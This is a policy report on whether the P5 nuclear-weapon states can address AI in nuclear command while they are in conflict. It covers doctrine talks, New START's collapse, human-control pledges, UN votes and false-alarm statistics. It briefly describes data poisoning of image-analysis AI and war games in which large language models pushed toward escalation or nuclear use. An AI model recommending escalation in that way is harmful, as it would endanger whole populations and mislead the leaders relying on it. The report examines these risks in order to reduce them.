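# Can the P5 process work on AI and nuclear risk while the great powers are in conflict?

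## What the P5 process is and where AI meets nuclear weapons

The P5 process is an informal series of consultations on nuclear weapons among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officials compare their nuclear doctrines, the declared policies on when and why each country would use nuclear weapons, and discuss how to reduce the risk of nuclear war by accident or misunderstanding. Russia's war in Ukraine has strained the forum since 2022, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Over the same years, militaries have begun to add artificial intelligence to the systems around nuclear weapons. Some analysts want the five countries to address this in the P5 process, but others doubt that governments so deeply at odds can do much about it.

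The five get their special status from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only these five qualify. The other members renounce nuclear weapons, accept inspection of their civilian nuclear programmes and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI obliges all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Roughly every five years, the members hold a Review Conference and try to adopt a final document by consensus. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside both the treaty and the P5 process. The name "P5" comes from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are the same countries, though some writers use "N5" instead.

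### Origins and working rules

In February 2008 Des Browne, then British defence secretary, offered to host a meeting of the five states' nuclear laboratories on the technical problem of verifying that a state has dismantled its warheads. According to *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), the agenda had widened by the time the first conference opened in London on 3 September 2009, and most of the participants were policy officials. The London joint statement covers verification, nuclear accidents and sharing information about doctrine (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)*, 2026). The 2005 Review Conference had failed to agree on a final document, and the five wanted to avoid a second failure in 2010. After the 2010 conference adopted an action plan, they began regular consultations with a meeting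 in Paris in 2011. Some accounts therefore date the process from 2009 and others from 2010.

One of the five acts as coordinator, or chair, for about a year at a time. The chair hosts the main conference and arranges the smaller meetings around it. Nothing compels a state to take its turn. France did not host a conference in 2017, although the five had announced one, and Russia did not convene one in 2018. Lower-ranking officials kept meeting through the gap, and China revived the formal conferences by hosting one in Beijing in January 2019. Russia passed the chair to China in 2024, Britain took over in September 2025, and France now holds it. A chair can at least set ambitions for the group. In the Arms Control Association's *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (2021), a French official hoped for concrete results on each of the five items in the group's workplan.

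Rank matters in these meetings because senior officials can commit their governments and technical experts usually cannot. The "principals" are officials at the level of undersecretary or deputy foreign minister. Ambassadors have also met in Geneva and Vienna, and experts have met in working groups, but heads of state have never taken part. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that since the invasion of Ukraine the five have mostly sent people two levels below the principals. He adds that some participants find the talk at this lower level more substantive. The most recent meeting was in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, and it is publicly known only because diplomats spoke anonymously for the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). None of the five governments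 had described what its officials discussed.

The process works by consensus, so one government can hold up a topic, a venue or a sentence in a joint text. Officials resist attempts to write down its procedures. Countryman reports that long disagreements over timing, venue, agenda and rank have served as excuses for avoiding more intensive work. A session on doctrine planned for November 2019 was postponed to January 2020 because one state's experts were unavailable. It had still not taken place by July, by which time the pandemic had made travel difficult. Agreement on substance can also break down. In 2013 the five jointly called for immediate negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb. By 2020 Russian officials were telling Hoell and Persbo that such a treaty was obsolete. A chair can propose discussing AI, but the other four must agree.

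### What the process is for

Countryman lists three purposes for the consultations: to help the five understand one another's doctrines and postures, to reassure the other NPT members that the treaty is still alive, and to lay the groundwork for the negotiations that Article VI requires. The five have done most on the first two. They produced a glossary of nuclear terms for the 2015 Review Conference, and in 2020 they made doctrine a permanent item on their agenda. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026), they also issued joint positions regularly until 2016 but have struggled to do so since, with their January 2022 statement on avoiding nuclear war a notable exception.

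The P5 process has never negotiated a treaty and has, at most, laid the groundwork for negotiation. Sahil Shah, writing in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls it "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body" and warns against placing expectations on it that it cannot meet. Hoell and Persbo point to a practical reason for keeping it consultative: some of the five would lose interest if they thought that talking committed them to a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) covers a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk that the three countries' presidents announced on 19 November. That dialogue is separate from the P5 process and does not include Britain or France.

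Some non-nuclear states complain that the process is a cartel whose members consult to keep their monopoly. Browne came to share the worry, saying in 2014 that he and his colleagues had meant to create a force for progress but had "inadvertently" created a cartel. Officials of the five answer that they brief groups of non-nuclear states on request, and that talking at all is an achievement when relations are so poor. The briefings partly answer the charge of secrecy but do not address the larger grievance, the slow pace of disarmament. Non-nuclear states differ in their views of the process. One diplomat from a group made up largely of US allies told Hoell and Persbo that the work on doctrine was "irreplaceably important", while an official from the more critical New Agenda Coalition said that the five "simply haven't done enough". By March 2026 Countryman had grown gloomier. Writing on the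 United States in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), he said that few non-nuclear states still believed the process was a meaningful step toward disarmament.

### Where AI enters nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and gives and carries out a nuclear order. States build and define it differently, and keep most of it secret. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Austin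 Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and former official of the US Joint Staff, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on where in this system a state puts it. An order passes through roughly six steps: sensing, assessing, advising, deciding, transmitting and delivering.

**Sensing.** US early warning relies on infrared and radar data, and computers already process much of it automatically. AI could merge the readings faster, compare them with past launches and add intelligence on an adversary's readiness. One danger is a false warning. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming US missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Another danger is missing a stealthy attack, and a state that fears this has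 a reason to automate further. Long thinks the added risk of false alarms is probably modest, given how automated the present system is. Su and colleagues are more worried, because there have been very few nuclear crises from which a machine could learn. The two views are compatible, because militaries have records of many missile launches from which software can learn what a launch looks like, but almost no data on what a signal means during a nuclear crisis.

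**Assessing.** Analysts must then work out what the signals mean and what the adversary intends. Machine learning already does much of the first sorting of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which receives more images than people could examine. An attacker can skew such a system's results by corrupting its training data, a technique called data poisoning. Analysts may not notice, because many AI models reach conclusions in ways that are hard to trace. Shah adds that AI weakens confidence that information is authentic and in the channels that carry it. Better analysis can also be dangerous. If AI helps one state find another's mobile missile launchers or submarines, the second state may doubt that its weapons would survive an attack and feel pressure to fire them early.

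**Advising.** A US president facing a nuclear decision has a reference binder, the "Black Book". Long imagines replacing it in stages: the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then software that predicts what the president wants to know, and finally software that recommends a course of action with its pros and cons. He finds each stage potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically and mistake it for one's own judgement. Another is that the advice may be poor. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, contributed to escalation or nuclear use.

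**Deciding.** China and the United States have rejected leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. The idea has a precedent in Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system that would enable a launch without further action by the leadership once someone had activated it and certain conditions held. Long suggests that a ruler who trusts neither generals nor successors might find an AI version attractive.

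Time is the more immediate problem at this step. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads explode. Outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms, and Washington believes that China may be moving the same way. AI could give leaders more time to think by detecting an attack earlier, but faster weapons and faster planning on the other side could take that time away. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the conflict with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The case is extreme because the two countries are so near each other, and neither belongs to the P5. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 argued that slowness is valuable because it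 leaves room for diplomacy through human channels.

**Transmitting.** US launch orders travel as short coded messages by landline and radio. If an attack cut some of the links, AI could reroute the messages, a use Long places toward the safer end of his scale. AI can also help attackers break into these networks. An intrusion meant only for spying could look like preparation for a strike, particularly if the network serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

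**Delivering.** If a missile failed at launch, AI could immediately work out whether another missile should take its target and which targets that would leave uncovered. Long sees a possible benefit, since a more efficient force might need fewer weapons, but he places software that redesigns an attack in real time among the riskier uses of AI. The weapon itself could also be autonomous. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues knew of no autonomous nuclear weapon in operation.

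### What is known about the five

The United States discloses the most. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that, besides image sorting, the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. In 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence said only that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. The French armed forces' ethics committee called in January 2025 for clear chains of responsibility wherever AI is used, but its opinion concerns military AI in general.

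Evidence on Russia and China is thinner. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper in December 2024 that his service was introducing AI to automate some routine operations and had not yet fully studied the technology. The US Defense Department says China is building a layered network of early-warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues found nothing that directly tied AI to it. Chinese experts write a good deal about the dangers of military AI, but their articles are better evidence of what worries them than of what the Chinese military has installed.

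In September 2026, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise and that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. She bases part of her case on the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, but those wars show only which tools militaries have, not which ones they have connected to nuclear forces. The strongest public evidence is of AI in supporting tasks, such as sorting images and defending networks. No public evidence shows any P5 state letting AI declare an attack or order a launch, though governments keep so much secret that this lack of evidence proves little.

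### Three questions for judging the process

People who argue over whether the P5 process "works" often mean different things by the word, and it helps to ask three separate questions.

- **Do the five meet?** This is the easiest to check. The rank of the officials and the gaps between sessions count as well as the number of meetings.
- **Do they explain themselves to one another?** Reading out a published doctrine is a weak form of explanation; answering a rival's questions about it is a stronger one. On AI, it would mean telling the others which steps between sensing and delivery rely on it. Outsiders have trouble judging this, because the talks are closed. At the London conference in 2020 the five declined to give a single example of a misunderstanding that their talks on doctrine had cleared up.
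- **Do they agree on anything new?** Repeating an old formula does not count. A shared rule on AI in early warning would, as would a crisis hotline linking all five capitals.

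## The January 2022 statement, the war in Ukraine and New START

Supporters and critics of the P5 process cite the same events. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five countries issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war, which grew out of a meeting of principals the month before. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and in February 2023 it suspended New START. Critics conclude that the statement was a promise that Russia soon made meaningless. Supporters answer that the five kept meeting during the war.

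### What the leaders signed

In the five-paragraph *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, published by the UK Government, the leaders call avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". They affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war".

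The commitments are softer, and most are old. Each country intends to maintain and strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The five repeat their assurances that they do not target these weapons at one another or any other state. They restate their Article VI obligation and stress the importance of complying with existing arms control agreements. They intend to keep looking for diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and an arms race.

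The January 2022 statement does not mention AI or any other new technology. It creates no hotline or working group and sets no dates, even for another meeting. The clause on national measures comes closest to covering AI, because a fault in an automated warning system could lead to unintended use of nuclear weapons. But the clause leaves the five countries to act separately, without requiring any of them to tell the others what they have done.

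The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" comes from the joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued in Geneva on 21 November 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). Some accounts, including Countryman's article, wrongly place it at their 1986 Reykjavik summit. Countryman also complains that in 2021 each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the original. They did add text, but the 1985 statement also contained more than that sentence. In it, Reagan and Gorbachev said they would not seek military superiority, agreed to speed up talks on halving their nuclear arsenals and on intermediate-range missiles, and asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. The larger weakness of the 2022 statement is that no arms negotiations accompanied it.

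In December 2021 the P5 submitted a joint paper on strategic risk reduction to the coming Review Conference. In *Nuclear Risks*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) cite the paper as a sign that the P5 talks on doctrine already dealt in some ways with the danger of a crisis escalating by mistake.

### The invasion and the fall in rank

American and Russian officials met in January 2022 for their bilateral dialogue on strategic stability. The United States paused that dialogue after the invasion, the Arms Control Association reported. In August Russia blocked the final document of the Review Conference because of its references to Ukraine. The draft would have committed Moscow and Washington to implement New START in full and to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired. In September Russia threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons in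 defence of its territory, which it defined to include the parts of Ukraine it was annexing.

Officials of the five states met in New York in August 2022, during the Review Conference, and again briefly in October. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the P5 process as on hold at the end of 2022 and reportedly limited to experts. That is closer to the record than the account in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, which says the process "stopped altogether".

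The principals stopped meeting after December 2021. Countryman writes that officials two levels below them met instead, but less often and only on nuclear posture and risk reduction. He attributes this to political leaders in London, Moscow, Paris and Washington, who resisted senior contact on a wide range of issues and insisted on "no business as usual" during the war. He says the lower-level meetings were still the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts.

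The five states sent junior delegations to their meeting in Dubai on 2 and 3 February 2023, but each included people from the foreign ministry, defence ministry and armed forces. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai*, took this as a sign that the states were serious. They discussed how to reduce the risk of nuclear war and agreed to meet again, without fixing a date.

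### Russia suspends New START

Eighteen days after the Dubai meeting, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To check the other's numbers, each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. The two also exchanged detailed data every six months and notified each other when weapons moved. By February 2023 they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law.

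Much of this had broken down before the suspension. The two countries had agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. In November it called off a meeting of the commission that handles disputes under the treaty. In January 2023 the State Department found that both actions breached the treaty.

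Putin stressed that Russia was suspending its participation, not withdrawing. The suspension law took effect on 28 February. Russia stopped sending the treaty's notifications and skipped the data exchange due in March. It said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would continue to announce launches of long-range land- and submarine-based missiles under a separate 1988 agreement (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023).

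The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and responded in steps, set out in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It withheld its own data in March. From 1 June it also withheld the treaty's notifications, flight data from missile tests, and visas for Russian inspectors. Like Russia, it kept to the numerical limits and continued the 1988 launch notices. It also continued to give notice of major exercises under a 1989 agreement.

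The effect on verification was clear within a year. In January 2024 the State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit during 2023 but said it could not certify this. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep observing the central limits, but, as Chatham House points out, his offer left out inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no agreement to keep the limits, so for the first time in more than 50 years the United States and Russia have no agreed ceiling on their strategic weapons.

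### Why a two-country treaty affects a five-country forum

China, France and Britain were never parties to New START, but all five states had discussed it in their talks. At the P5 conference in Washington in 2012, the delegations heard about lessons from carrying out the treaty and toured the American centre that handles its notifications. In Geneva the next year, Russia and the United States jointly briefed the other three on how it was working. The joint statements, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), present these sessions as part of the work on transparency and mutual confidence. The suspension removed the subject of such briefings. The other three also lost a regular public count of Russia's forces. The last count, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers.

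Talks about doctrine are harder to judge without such facts, because a government can describe a restrained policy while its forces grow. In 2023, 14 non-government experts from the five countries met in Montreux to compare their views of nuclear risk. Baklitskiy and Opatowski's report on the retreat links the loss of treaties and transparency most directly to inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows into nuclear use through misperception or miscalculation. Each side now depends more on satellites and on its analysts' judgement, and militaries already use AI to sort images. Inspectors and declared locations used to provide an independent check on that work. New START also barred each side from hiding its weapons from the other's satellites.

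The suspension also hardened a political dispute over whether governments can discuss nuclear risk apart from the war. The United States had linked the two when it paused its dialogue with Russia in 2022. By 2 June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, was arguing for separating them and offering talks without preconditions. According to Breaking Defense, Sullivan proposed that the five agree to notify one another of missile launches, and suggested that this could build momentum for further measures, such as keeping a human in the loop. A Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that disconnecting arms control from the general political context was "not an option". In a statement that February, the ministry had itself used the phrase "no business as usual" about New START and cited Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, according to *Nuclear arms control involving China,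 Russia and the United States*, Wan's chapter in SIPRI's 2024 yearbook.

Putin also said that the French and British arsenals would have to be taken into account before Russia would discuss the treaty's future. The United States wanted China in any future agreement, but China would not join until Russia and the United States had made large cuts. The end of the treaty has therefore given the P5 more to discuss and made agreement among them less likely.

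### The meetings from 2022 to mid-2025

All the meetings in the table took place at expert or working level.

| Date and place | Chair | Topics made public | Outcome made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, New York | United States | None | None |
| October 2022, New York | United States | None | None |
| 2–3 February 2023, Dubai | United States | Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Agreement to meet again |
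| 13–14 June 2023, Cairo | United States | Strategic risk reduction; doctrine and policy | None |
| August 2023, Vienna | United States | None | None |
| September or October 2023 (accounts differ), New York | Russia | None | None |
| 29 February 2024, Riyadh | Russia | None | None |
| 23 July 2024, Geneva | Russia | None | None |
| 4 December 2024, Dubai | China | Nuclear doctrines | Agreement that the discussion was timely |

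The Cairo meeting is the supporters' best evidence because it came less than four months after the suspension and days after the latest American countermeasures. Defence officials again attended. The US delegation included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, according to Fox Business' *US organizes nuclear weapons meeting with China, Russia, France, UK*. The State Department praised the "professional approach of the delegations" in a release quoted by Al-Monitor, but announced no result.

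None of the public announcements of these meetings mentions AI. The most closely related topic is keeping a human in the loop on decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States, as chair, sought to discuss this along with launch notifications and an emergency communications network for the five states. No public account shows whether the other four took up the human-in-the-loop question. Chatham House writes that Russia has shown little interest in dealing with emerging technologies in the P5 setting, which may help explain why the announcements don't mention AI.

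Russia took the chair in August 2023. The month before, its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had said that the work was "not useless" but did not justify "inflated expectations". In February 2024 Vladimir Leontiev, an adviser to Russia's foreign minister, saw no basis for strategic stability talks in any format, including the P5. The five met in Riyadh later that month. None of the participants discussed the meeting's outcomes in public, according to Liang (2024) in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. TASS reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry described the meeting as part of Russia's commitments as coordinator. Attending required little of Russia and let it meet its duties as chair, so its presence is weak evidence that it wanted agreement. In May Ryabkov complained that the five had no "full-fledged interaction" and blamed the three Western members, in remarks published in the PIR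 Center's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov met with students* (2024).

China's turn began after the Geneva meeting in July 2024. Its announcement of the Dubai session that December was more informative than Russia's had been, describing a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" meant to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. China's rivals disliked one way it used the forum. It had held nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 but then declined to schedule another round. Countryman, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2026, says that China treats taking part in the P5 process as an adequate substitute for direct talks with Washington. P5 meetings can therefore supplement bilateral talks or give a state a reason to avoid them.

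### What the two readings establish

The critics have a strong case about the statement itself, though its wording complicates the charge of a broken promise. The leaders called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states a foremost responsibility, and Ukraine is not a nuclear-weapon state. But Russia's threats of September 2022 are hard to reconcile with the line that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, since Russia was extending those threats to cover land it had just seized. Participants at the Montreux retreat feared that states might come to see nuclear deterrence as a way to enable aggression. Russia also suspended New START within 14 months of the pledge on complying with arms control agreements. Chatham House concludes that the loss of trust in Russia has made it difficult for the five to issue further statements or act together.

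The war may not be the only reason the five stopped agreeing on anything new, since their joint positions had already become rare after 2016. Even between the United States and Russia, the 1988 agreement on launch notices survived the suspension, the countermeasures and the worst period of relations in decades. It is narrow, requires little of either side, and protects both from mistaking a test for an attack. A similar agreement on AI in early warning might last longer than a general declaration. However, Reagan and Gorbachev's governments signed the 1988 agreement during a thaw, so its survival is evidence that adversaries can keep such an agreement, but not that they can negotiate one in wartime.

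Supporters of the P5 process can show that the five governments meet. They held nine known sessions between August 2022 and December 2024, while the United States, Britain and France were arming Ukraine against Russia. Supporters have less evidence that the five explain themselves to one another. That evidence rests largely on unnamed participants who, by Countryman's account, found the lower-level talks more substantive. A year later, in his piece for the European Leadership Network, Countryman called the recent consultations "infrequent, lower-level, and less substantive", with "virtually no visible accomplishments". Both remarks can be true, since experts may talk more freely than deputy ministers and still achieve less than the process did in its early years. But neither remark comes with an example of something one government learned from another.

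The talks produced almost no new agreements. After three years, the only public results were a decision to meet again and a shared view that discussing doctrine was timely. The principals, who could have committed their governments to more, did not meet.

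## The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear use

The AI measure that analysts most often propose for the P5 is a shared promise that humans will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It looks like the easiest agreement available because China, France, Britain and the United States have each made some version of the promise since 2022, though Russia has not. But none of the five supported the resolution on the subject when the UN General Assembly voted on it in December 2025.

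### What the five have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the first joint commitment in July 2022, in a working paper for the Review Conference. They undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings and analysis a leader relies on, as well as the launch order. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, point to another clause that bears on AI without mentioning it, in which the three states promise procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. Because a working paper records only the position of the states that submit it, the three did not need Russian or Chinese consent, but their commitment has no legal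 force and does not bind other states.

The United States and Britain have also made this promise separately. Herbert Lin, a Stanford University specialist in technology and security, quotes both versions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. The United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain guarantees "human political control of our nuclear weapons", however it uses AI.

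The United States then tried to bring in more countries. In February 2023 it put the joint wording on human control of nuclear use into a draft declaration on military AI. It removed the wording before launching the declaration that November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording appeared again in September 2024 in a document from REAIM, an international summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, including France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

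Two months later China accepted narrower wording. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This understanding matters because it is between two nuclear rivals, while the 2022 paper came from three allies. But it covers only the decision, not the sensing, assessment and advice that come before it, and the two leaders set up no procedure for putting it into practice.

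In May 2024 a US official publicly urged Russia and China to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons, but Russia made no matching declaration. Its nuclear doctrine, revised that November, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not address what AI may do beforehand. At UN talks on military AI, Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Russia has thus resisted new rules without openly rejecting the principle of human control.

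The Trump administration's position is less clear. In its own statement on the nuclear resolutions in November 2025, the US delegation neither repeated the pledge nor withdrew it, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It referred other delegations to a joint explanation that France had delivered for the three Western allies. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That policy did not lapse when Biden left office, but it is weaker evidence of Trump's intentions than a renewed promise to Xi would be.

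### How the five voted at the United Nations

Mexico drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to explain those policies voluntarily in "relevant forums". The P5 process could be one of these forums. Mexico told the committee that the text created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

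The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. On the same day it adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The table combines the vote totals from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* with the commitments that the nuclear resolution credits to each state.

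| State | Commitment credited in the resolution | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Human control over the decision, affirmed with the United States | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| France | Human control over informing and executing decisions | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Russia | None | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control over informing and executing decisions | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
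| United States | Human control over the decision, affirmed with China | Against | Against |

The resolution attributes the 2022 wording to France and Britain alone, although the United States helped write it. The resolution gives no reason for omitting the United States.

The five gave different reasons for withholding support. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. Russia said the Assembly should not take up the issue until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. This objection supports using a forum like the P5 process, but it may also be a way of avoiding the subject, given Russia's lack of interest in discussing new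 technologies there.

A state can vote against the resolution and still oppose automated launches, because the resolution's demand for control and oversight covers whole command systems, well beyond the decision that Biden and Xi discussed. Some non-nuclear states shared the Western complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but regretted that the text did not better reflect how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt took the opposite view, saying that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

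The United States opposed the broader resolution in 2025, after supporting a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. This objection applies more to the UN than to private talks among five governments, but it would still make Washington wary of a P5 text that looked like the start of regulation.

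The nuclear resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, promoted the initiative in Madrid that November without giving the result of any new vote. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

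### What the promise leaves out

A state can keep its commitment to human control and still make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose a warning system wrongly identifies 0.1% of harmless events, such as civilian rocket launches, as attacks. If it screens 10,000 harmless events, it raises 10 false alarms (10,000 × 0.001). The state keeps its commitment by having a human review each alarm and decide what to do, but that person could still mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

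Suppose that one real attack occurs alongside the 10,000 harmless events and the system detects it. The human receives 11 alarms, only one of them real, so any given alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. Someone who knows only that the system is right about 99.9% of harmless events could easily assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. These numbers are invented, and states keep their actual error rates secret, but the same problem arises whenever attacks are far rarer than the harmless events that resemble them.

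Lin imagines a command chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses them and gives the national leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader is technically in the loop but has only the information the software supplies, and people tend to defer to computers. Lin adds that governments have not made clear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warnings. The 2022 wording comes closer to covering that assessment than the Biden-Xi formula does, but the three allies did not define "involvement", so an officer who merely forwards the software's assessment might count.

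A leader's judgement is of little use without a source of information that does not depend on the same software. If a second warning system also errs on 0.1% of harmless events, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both will be wrong about only one harmless event in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The benefit shrinks if the two systems learned from the same data or receive the same signals. In November 1979 a training tape caused a false alarm on a live American warning computer. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, since a realistic exercise imitates every signal that a real attack would produce. Recognising the error required information from outside those data.

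The 2022 promise of a deliberate process matters because independent checks take time. A policy of launching land-based missiles on warning leaves little time for them. Lin notes that a state without vulnerable missile silos would have less need for such a policy, though he takes no position on whether to remove the silos.

Testing is also difficult. To be 95% confident that a system's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million. Nobody can measure how often it would miss a nuclear missile attack in real conditions, because no such attack has happened. Testers have to rely on simulations, and RSIS warns that a system that does well in them may still fail in operation.

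A fail-safe review brings these checks together. A government examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, intrusion or faulty technology could lead to unintended use. For AI, reviewers could trace a false signal through the system, or check whether operators can disconnect the software and continue without it. The US Congress ordered an independent review of American nuclear systems in its defence act for 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants other nuclear states to conduct their own. A review is politically easy because a government can act on the findings without showing them to a rival, but the other four P5 states would have to trust that it was thorough. Reviews would also be a practical way to act on the clause on national measures in the January 2022 statement.

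### Whether an agreement needs verification

Lin doubts that states can agree on international limits on AI in nuclear command, because any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but AI development happens indoors, much of it in private companies. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a state determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose.

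The argument is most convincing for his first case, AI that helps one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. Cheating there could bring a large military advantage, so an unverified promise would be worth little. A state has less reason to break a promise to keep humans in charge of launches, because doing so also exposes it to accidental war. A government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might still want an automatic response, but a promise can survive with less checking when keeping it also serves the state that made it.

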